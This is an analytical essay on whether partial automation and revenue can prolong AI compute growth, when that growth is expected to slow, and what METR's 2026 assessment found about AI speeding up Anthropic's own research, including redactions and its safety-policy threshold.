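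Naam says he could be wrong and asks for better data. Part of his case is that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating, so METR's later findings about Anthropic would weaken that case if outsiders could confirm them. A different test, based on Lambert's argument, is whether agents can improve a model on many measures at once without damaging its other abilities.

Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback loops are currently too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. In a METR research note (2026), two of these researchers say they considered shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments, and did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much improvements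 in models speed up algorithmic progress, and the paper lists measurements that AI companies could publish to help find out.

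## The view that partial automation sustains investment and prolongs compute growth

A third view is that the date of the compute slowdown depends partly on automation, whereas the first two treat it as independent of what AI developers do. Companies earn money from AI systems that can do only part of a job, and they can spend it on chips. If the systems sell well enough, the slowdown will come later, and developers will have more time to reach full automation first.

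Partial automation can sustain investment even if the systems are not very good at research. An agent that writes reliable code but can't tell a promising idea from a dull one won't speed up AI research much, but thousands of companies will still pay for the code.

### From selling agents to buying chips

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this process a flywheel. Customers buy AI services, developers spend the revenue on compute, and the compute produces better services. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, similarly argues that developers might not risk hundreds of billions of dollars on an untested idea, but growing sales would give them evidence at each stage that the next investment was worth making.

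The process starts with agents that are cheap enough to be useful despite their mistakes. In Todd's example, a coding agent costs $0.30 to run on a task that would take a person an hour and cost $30. Even if an employee on the same pay spends twenty minutes checking the result, the total is only about $10. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

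These sales bring in far more than it costs to serve the customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But research and other expenses led to an operating loss. In the third quarter, its operating margin was minus 3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Sales roughly cover the company's current spending, so it needs outside money to expand.

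Investors supply that money because they expect sales to keep growing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its first public share sale in November 2026, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Its long contracts for chips and data centres also give cloud companies, which own most of the data centres and rent them out, a reason to borrow and build more.

Developers also want compute for their own research agents, whether or not customers want more. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, discusses Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning the automation of AI research, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a reason to buy chips for research even when they bring in no immediate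 revenue.

If investors came to share that belief, there would be almost no obvious limit on what they might pay. Epoch AI cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work and the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output. The model shows how strong the incentive could become, but real investors don't know whether any training run will automate all work.

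### The size of the spending

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because they come from a filing with the US securities regulator, summarised in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI filed confidentially, so outsiders have to rely on company remarks, unnamed sources and estimates such as Todd's. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending that the large cloud companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta report each quarter. The Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24) gives a Bank of America forecast for next year.

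| Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing (Mint) |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company filing (Mint) |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases | $900.9 billion | Company filing (Observer) |
| Growth of OpenAI's revenue | 3–4x a year | Outside estimate (Todd) |
| Four cloud companies' capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | over $210 billion | Total of company reports (Fitzgerald) |
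| The same companies' capital spending, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Total of company guidance (Fitzgerald) |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 | $1,163 billion | Bank of America estimate (LaC News24) |

Revenue is growing quickly but is still small compared with spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, which is less than a tenth of what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Other customers also pay for those data centres, but much of the money for them comes from the companies' older businesses and from borrowing. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

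Earlier in 2026 Todd asked whether Anthropic could continue to grow about 10x a year after catching up with OpenAI, or would slow to OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's revenue grew about 46% between the second and third quarters, a pace of about 4.5x a year. That is closer to OpenAI's rate, but one quarter isn't much evidence. Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter partly to strong competition and unpopular models, and expects growth to pick up again.

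### How much delay the money can buy

Revenue has to grow enormously to postpone the slowdown for long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 2.5x a year. If costs keep rising at that rate, a company with twice as much money as it expected can stay on the trend for only nine months longer, and one with ten times as much can stay on it for two and a half years longer.

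Anthropic's commitments roughly indicate how far its present funding reaches. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about four times the company's annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, about half of the total falls due through 2030, which leaves an average of around $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If payments roughly follow the delivery of compute, the signed contracts cover about one more year of fourfold growth and then a much slower rise. Anthropic would have to sign many more contracts to stay on the trend, and Mowshowitz expects that it will need to.

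More money may also raise the price of chips without producing many more of them. Todd argues that the rent for a chip should move towards the value of the work AI systems can do on it. By his estimate, an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If such workers became good enough to replace office staff at $50 an hour, the rent could rise substantially. Rents had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote.

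Todd sees higher rents as a reason to build more data centres, which would help sustain the cycle of investment and compute growth. But until those data centres open, each dollar of revenue buys less compute. One developer can outbid another for the existing chips, so its compute may grow quickly while the industry's total does not.

### AI in chip design and production

Automation could also increase compute by improving chips or making them easier to produce. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* surveys the feedback loops that AI systems might set off once they can fully replace human workers. Forethought distinguishes three such loops by what the AI systems improve.

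The software loop could cause a software intelligence explosion. Developers can use its results on chips they already own, so the delay may be only weeks or months. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do research and design work for companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Engineers still have to test each new design, factories have to manufacture the chips, and cloud companies have to install them, so most of the benefit arrives much later. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots help to build the factories and equipment that make chips. This loop has the longest delay, because factories take years to build.

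The chip technology loop could noticeably soften a slowdown in compute growth. Epoch AI reports that AI chip performance per dollar has improved 1.3x a year. With spending growing 2.5x a year, compute grows 3.25x a year. If AI systems doubled the pace of chip improvement, performance per dollar would rise about 1.7x a year. Spending growth could then fall to 1.9x a year without slowing compute growth.

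Better chip designs can also ease shortages that money alone can't. A chip that does more operations per watt gets more compute from the same power station. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis in which chips could still improve at least 50-fold, so physical limits need not end these gains soon.

However, doubling the pace is a large assumption, because AI systems would have to speed up testing and manufacturing as well as design. As Erdil and Barnett argue, AI would first have to be in use throughout the chip industry, and Reed doubts that developers could quickly collect the data to train it to do TSMC's work. Even if AI systems were speeding up chip design today, few of the resulting chips would reach data centres before the late 2020s. Partial automation is therefore more likely to prolong compute growth first through revenue and later through better chips.

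### Where the process could break down

The most immediate difficulty is the time it takes to build new factories, memory and power supplies, however much money a company has. Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because outside companies were late delivering computing capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than compute, although it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

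People who hold this view can reply that early revenue gives suppliers time to respond. If agents became profitable only in 2029, the money would arrive too late to build much before 2030. Companies are already signing long-term contracts, and suppliers can build for them now. Developers can also pay to get around some shortages. Observer describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic agreed to commit $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify it. This reply is fairly convincing for power, where Epoch AI also points to solar panels with batteries. It is weaker for chip factories, which have fewer substitutes.

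Another difficulty is that companies may buy AI services before they know whether the services raise their profits. Even at Google, managers have acknowledged that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times. Customers can also misjudge how much they benefit. Todd mentions a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI made them.

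Todd answers that revenue is harder to game than any test of AI ability, because customers have to pay real money. Many of Anthropic's customers also pay by usage, so they can cut back as soon as they are disappointed. Their growing use is good evidence that they find the agents valuable, but weaker evidence that they will still think so after measuring the effect on their profits.

Investors could also lose patience first. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after expenses and capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were short by $45.2 billion, according to Finance.ua, and the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that borrowing has also become more expensive. Epoch AI expects that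 if AI capabilities stalled, companies might stop paying for larger training runs and focus on serving existing models cheaply.

So far, investors have become more selective but have kept investing. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, while the main US stock indices fell by more than 2%. But some of the money comes from companies that profit from the spending, such as Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If agents stopped improving, these companies could lose both a customer and the value of their investment, just when Anthropic needed more money from them.

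### A gradual slowdown, partly offset

If agents keep selling but remain short of full automation, compute growth will probably slow gradually, and automation will make up for part of the loss. This is close to Todd's middle scenario. Epoch AI is more optimistic about compute. It expects the present trend to continue until 2030 and says growing confidence in AI's returns could push investment above that trend.

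The Bank of America estimate fits a gradual slowdown. The four cloud companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If they accounted for all of the bank's $1,163 billion, their spending would grow by about 60% in 2027. The estimate may include other companies, in which case the four companies' spending would grow more slowly. Either way, they would still buy far more chips than in any previous year.

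In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12x a year. Suppose that without revenue from agents, growth in physical compute would fall from 4x to 1.5x a year, and effective compute would grow only 4.5x. Now suppose the revenue keeps physical compute growing 2.5x a year, and agents also make software progress 1.2 times as fast, about the speedup in AI progress that Todd thought AI tools were already providing in early 2026. Software efficiency would then rise 3.7x a year instead of 3x, and effective compute would grow about 9x. The agents would recover more than half of the lost growth, even though they couldn't do all of AI research.

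Developers and cloud companies are spending on the expectation that agents will keep improving. If they stopped improving, revenue, investment and help with research would all fall short together. Compute growth could then slow sooner and more sharply than if companies had never borrowed on that expectation.

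## When growth in compute is expected to slow

Growth in compute can refer to the compute used in training runs, the world's stock of AI chips, or spending on chips and data centres. These grow at different speeds, so they may slow in different years.

### Current growth rates

Training runs have grown fastest. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has risen about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Data on newer models are scarce. *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates Anthropic's Mythos at about $10^{27}$ FLOP, because 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40% of their top speed would perform slightly more than that.

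The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the stock tripled that year. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grows 2.6x in a year.

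The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Spending is growing more slowly than new computing capacity because each dollar buys more computing power every year. Josh You estimates that the large cloud companies' capital spending is growing about 70% a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the computing power bought each year grows by a factor of about 2.5 (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in new capacity.

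Compute would therefore keep growing for years even if spending stopped growing. If the stock of compute grew 2.6x last year and companies spent the same amount this year and next, the stock would still grow about 1.9x this year and 1.7x next year, because each dollar buys 49% more compute each year. These figures ignore chips that wear out.

Training compute can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs stayed the same length while their compute kept growing 5x a year and the stock grew 2.6x a year, a single run would need a quarter of the world's chips about three and a half years later.

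### Longer runs and larger shares

A developer can't keep lengthening its training runs, because a rival that starts later can use better methods and chips. In July 2025 Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile.

A simple model reproduces their figure. To release a model on a given date, a developer has to start a run of length $T$ that much earlier, and so misses the improvements made in the meantime. If software and hardware together improve at a continuous rate $g$, then

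$$\text{effective compute} \propto T e^{-gT},$$

which is largest when $T = 1/g$. Emberson and Edelman assume that software improves 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.4$ per year. The best length is then $1/1.4$ of a year, or 8.6 months.

The length of training runs has been growing by about 1.4x a year. At that rate, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Emberson and Edelman attribute about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If training compute is now growing 5x a year, growth would fall to about 3.6x a year once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. Automated research could cause runs to reach this limit sooner. If software improved 9x a year instead of 3x, the best length for a run would be less than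 five months.

The leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips, but only up to a point. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about 4x a year. Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew 4x a year while the world's stock grew 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

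After that, the two companies' compute could grow little faster than the world's stock of it. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. He doesn't expect AI progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, since chips would keep improving and the stock would keep growing.

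### Power, chips and memory

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* that the largest training run technically possible by 2030 would use about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, or 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4. Training compute was then growing about 4x a year, and they concluded that this pace could continue until the end of the decade.

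Sevilla and colleagues estimated how large a training run each input would allow. Electricity would allow a run of between $2 \times 10^{28}$ and $2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP if a developer spread it across data centres in the United States. Chip production would allow $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, and training data $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$. Unavoidable delays within the training computation would matter only above about $3 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. They expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips.

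They based the power requirement on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 16,000 H100s and 27 MW to train. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama required, or roughly 6 GW. They thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so the developer would probably have to divide the run among several sites.

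Epoch AI's later report *What will AI look like in 2030?* puts less weight on electricity as a constraint. It projects training runs of about $10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030 and says that electricity is unlikely to be a bottleneck before 2028. Developers are building their own generators and have already begun to spread training across several data centres.

In 2025 the tighter limits were on chip production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks as high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC said in January it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity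 in 2026, and that customers were still asking for more. Even so, supply can rise quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs, Google's AI chips, that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Training runs could grow more slowly than their present 5x a year and still reach the $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP that Sevilla and colleagues, writing in 2024, thought possible by 2030. Reaching that size from about $10^{27}$ FLOP in 2026 would take a 200-fold increase, or a little under 4x a year.

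### Finance

Sevilla and colleagues left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spend more than they bring in, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing.

So far lenders have been willing. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs. Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part pays 8.5%. (The protected lenders also get their money back first, so Broadcom's promise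 explains only some of the difference.)

Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Broadcom's financing arrangement is good evidence for this over the next year or two, but weaker evidence about 2028. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of computing systems by the end of that year. If Broadcom backed that much on similar terms, it would be guaranteeing several hundred billion dollars of other companies' debt, and lenders might then doubt the guarantee as well as the borrower.

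### Construction time

Even with enough money, developers have to wait for data centres, power plants and factories to be built. According to an essay from Epoch AI, these waits will slow compute growth by themselves. This assumes that investors will pay for expansion in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait to see what each stage earns before paying for the next.

The time between planning a project and using the result is its lead time. Larger investments have longer lead times because they require more new construction:

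| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

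Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors therefore wait longer for evidence at each stage, and the next expansion starts later. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when the essay appeared, and that amount was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects this around 2035.

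Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it assumes that delays accumulate as the stock grows. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so at one year per tenfold increase, counting each delay only once would add less than two years. Epoch AI also says the added lead time could be as little as four months per tenfold increase.

Even reaching $1 trillion at the later date, 2035, would require spending to grow about 1.5x a year. If computing power per dollar kept rising 49% a year, OpenAI's physical compute would then grow about 2.3x a year.

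Evidence from 2026 supports Epoch AI's estimate of lead times but not yet its prediction that they would slow growth in compute. Developers can build a gigawatt data centre in about 2.1 years, close to the essay's estimate. But Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, both faster than the 2.2x a year from which growth was expected to slow.

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. He expected little growth beyond xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend when two much larger sites open around the end of that year. One is Meta's Hyperion, which the lead-time essay forecast for late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 the largest known site had computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, slightly more than the trend implies. Cottier warns that planned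 sites are more likely to open late than early.

These results don't refute the argument, because the longest delays it describes come from building new chip factories. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown by taking a larger share of the chips that existing factories produce. A stricter test will come when they can't increase that share any further. But the assumption that investors wait for results already looks too strong, since Anthropic's lenders committed money well before its revenue surged.

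### How a slowdown would affect training, experiments and customers

Growth in the size of training runs is the most vulnerable to a slowdown. Training runs have grown faster than companies' stocks of chips, partly because they have become longer. Once a developer can no longer lengthen its runs or give them a larger share of its chips, the runs can grow only as fast as its stock of chips, even if that stock is still growing as quickly as before.

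If growth in the stock of chips slows first, a developer can choose whether to protect its training runs or its experiments. The lead-time essay suggests that companies could keep training runs growing 5x a year for another one or two years by moving chips to them from other work. Researchers would then have fewer chips for experiments. A developer could instead protect its experiments by making the final training run smaller, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.

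Shrinking the final training run frees much compute for experiments only if the run is large. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If a final run takes a fifth of a company's research compute and experiments take the rest, halving the run would give experiments only 12.5% more compute, and the company could not repeat the gain every year.

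Customers would compete with research for chips. Emberson and Sevilla, in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), estimate that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips can process is growing 3–4x a year. Demand seems to be growing about 10x a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that keeps chips for research therefore gives up more and more revenue. However, chips have been improving faster at running agents than at raw computation. Capacity for agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x, so a compute slowdown may limit the number of automated researchers less than it limits training.

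### Published dates

Two forum posts give later growth rates for training. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress which once took six years would take 20 to 25. If the starting point is 5x a year, this means about 1.5x to 1.7x. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the leading model of 2031 will use only 11 times the pretraining compute of the 2028 model, or about 2.2x a year. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.)

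| Source | What slows, and when | Growth rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, on run length | Training runs, around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029) | 5x a year falls to about 3.6x | Software and hardware keep improving at past rates, and developers don't compensate with more chips |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Training runs, after 2027–2029 | About 1.5–1.7x a year | AI does not reach crucial capabilities first |
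| Todd, for 80,000 Hours | Training compute, soon after 2028 | At least 3x a year until then | Chips and electricity become scarce |
| *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* | Pretraining, between 2028 and 2031 | About 2.2x a year | The projection covers pretraining only |
| Epoch AI, on shares of compute | OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, within a few years | 4x a year falls towards the world's rate, recently about 3x | The two companies keep growing faster than the industry |
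| Epoch AI, on lead times | A company's stock, gradually, with $1 trillion reached in 2035 instead of 2030 | 2.2x a year in dollars falls to an average of about 1.5x | Investors wait for results, and delays accumulate |
| Epoch AI, on trends to 2030 | No slowdown in training before 2030 | 4–5x a year | Investment keeps growing |

Growth in the compute used for training runs could slow as early as 2027 or continue at its present rate until 2030. Emberson and Edelman's interval includes the possibility that runs have already reached their maximum useful length. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Growth would slow modestly when training runs stop getting longer, probably between 2027 and 2029. A larger slowdown is likely when the leading companies run out of other companies' chips to take over. On Josh You's figures, that would happen between about 2028 and 2031,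 although revenue from AI could delay it.

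## How far AI research has been automated so far

Automation is harder to measure than growth in compute. Analysts can use sales figures and accounts to estimate how many chips companies have bought, but AI research goes on inside a few companies that publish little about how they do it. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November after studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks.

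### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers worked with records that AI companies normally keep secret. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of them, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of gains in training efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, the volume of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

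The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

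Anthropic has never released three of the models behind this estimate. It finished training them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They matter because someone who looked only at public models could explain the faster progress as a single jump, at Mythos. Todd had warned earlier in the year that Mythos was just one data point, and that its scores might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. The philosopher Toby Ord later raised a similar objection to METR's estimate, arguing that if Mythos was a one-off jump from a much larger training run, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen.

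The unreleased models weaken Ord's objection but don't remove it. If Mythos had been a single jump, later models should have returned to the old rate of improvement. Instead, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that including the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9x, from the 1.7x in Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. But three models from a four-month period are a short record for telling a lasting change from a temporary one.

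The confidence interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it covers how precisely the benchmarks measure each model but not METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the tests. A capability index has no natural unit, so the size of the step a model takes when it starts solving very hard problems depends on how the analyst thinks difficulty is distributed among the problems. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about this distribution gave accelerations from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that most fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies.

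METR's overall conclusion is therefore less precise than its benchmark result. Most of the team think that the pace on well-specified tasks has probably about doubled, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out in reply to Ord that the benchmark scores are the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and weren't METR's main reason for this conclusion.

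METR is more credible here because its researchers had expected a different result. They write that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and he now says he was seriously wrong. People who change their minds after seeing private evidence are more persuasive than people whose opinions it confirms, but Greenblatt was reacting to the same public version as everyone else.

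### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more training compute each year, but steady growth, such as fourfold a year, adds the same amount to progress every year, so it can't explain why progress became faster. Faster growth in experiment compute could still have contributed.

The remaining possible causes included hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says METR doesn't think they can account for how long it has lasted. METR believes they played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI.

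The 80% is AI's share of the increase in the speed of progress. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would still be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This 1.7 figure is the closest thing to an outside estimate of AI's current effect on a leading company's overall progress, but it rests on two uncertain judgements.

There is little public evidence for the second of those judgements. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but other things at Anthropic also changed in those months. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup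 came from AI.

### Bottlenecks, and what METR could not publish

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly hold back progress in the next twelve months. This counts against the view that research labour is already of little use without more chips. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the strongest claims about bottlenecks can't be right if extra labour has already doubled the pace of progress. He still thinks a shortage of compute could limit progress later, and says the report changed his mind only slightly on this point.

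His caution seems right, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and the dispute is about what happens once that growth slows. METR's forecast ends after twelve months, before most of the expected dates for a slowdown. METR also says it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and isn't confident in its current view.

Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information in return for being allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers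 nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. It says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up research. He also promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

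METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which makes any later period look fast by comparison. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes missed gains that matter in practice. In mathematics, for example, Rodriguez notes that benchmark scores have not been rising much faster, even though AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

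### Anthropic's changing account of its own progress

The assessment also tested Anthropic's public claims. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa also reported that METR calculated from one of the report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

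Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has consequences even though it is trivial as a measurement. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

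Anthropic soon moved towards METR's position. It said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that in a later filing it declared the threshold crossed, based on both current progress and the models it expects next. Anthropic has a reason to delay such an announcement, since crossing the threshold obliges it to take expensive security measures, but as a company selling shares it also has a reason to tell investors that its research is accelerating.

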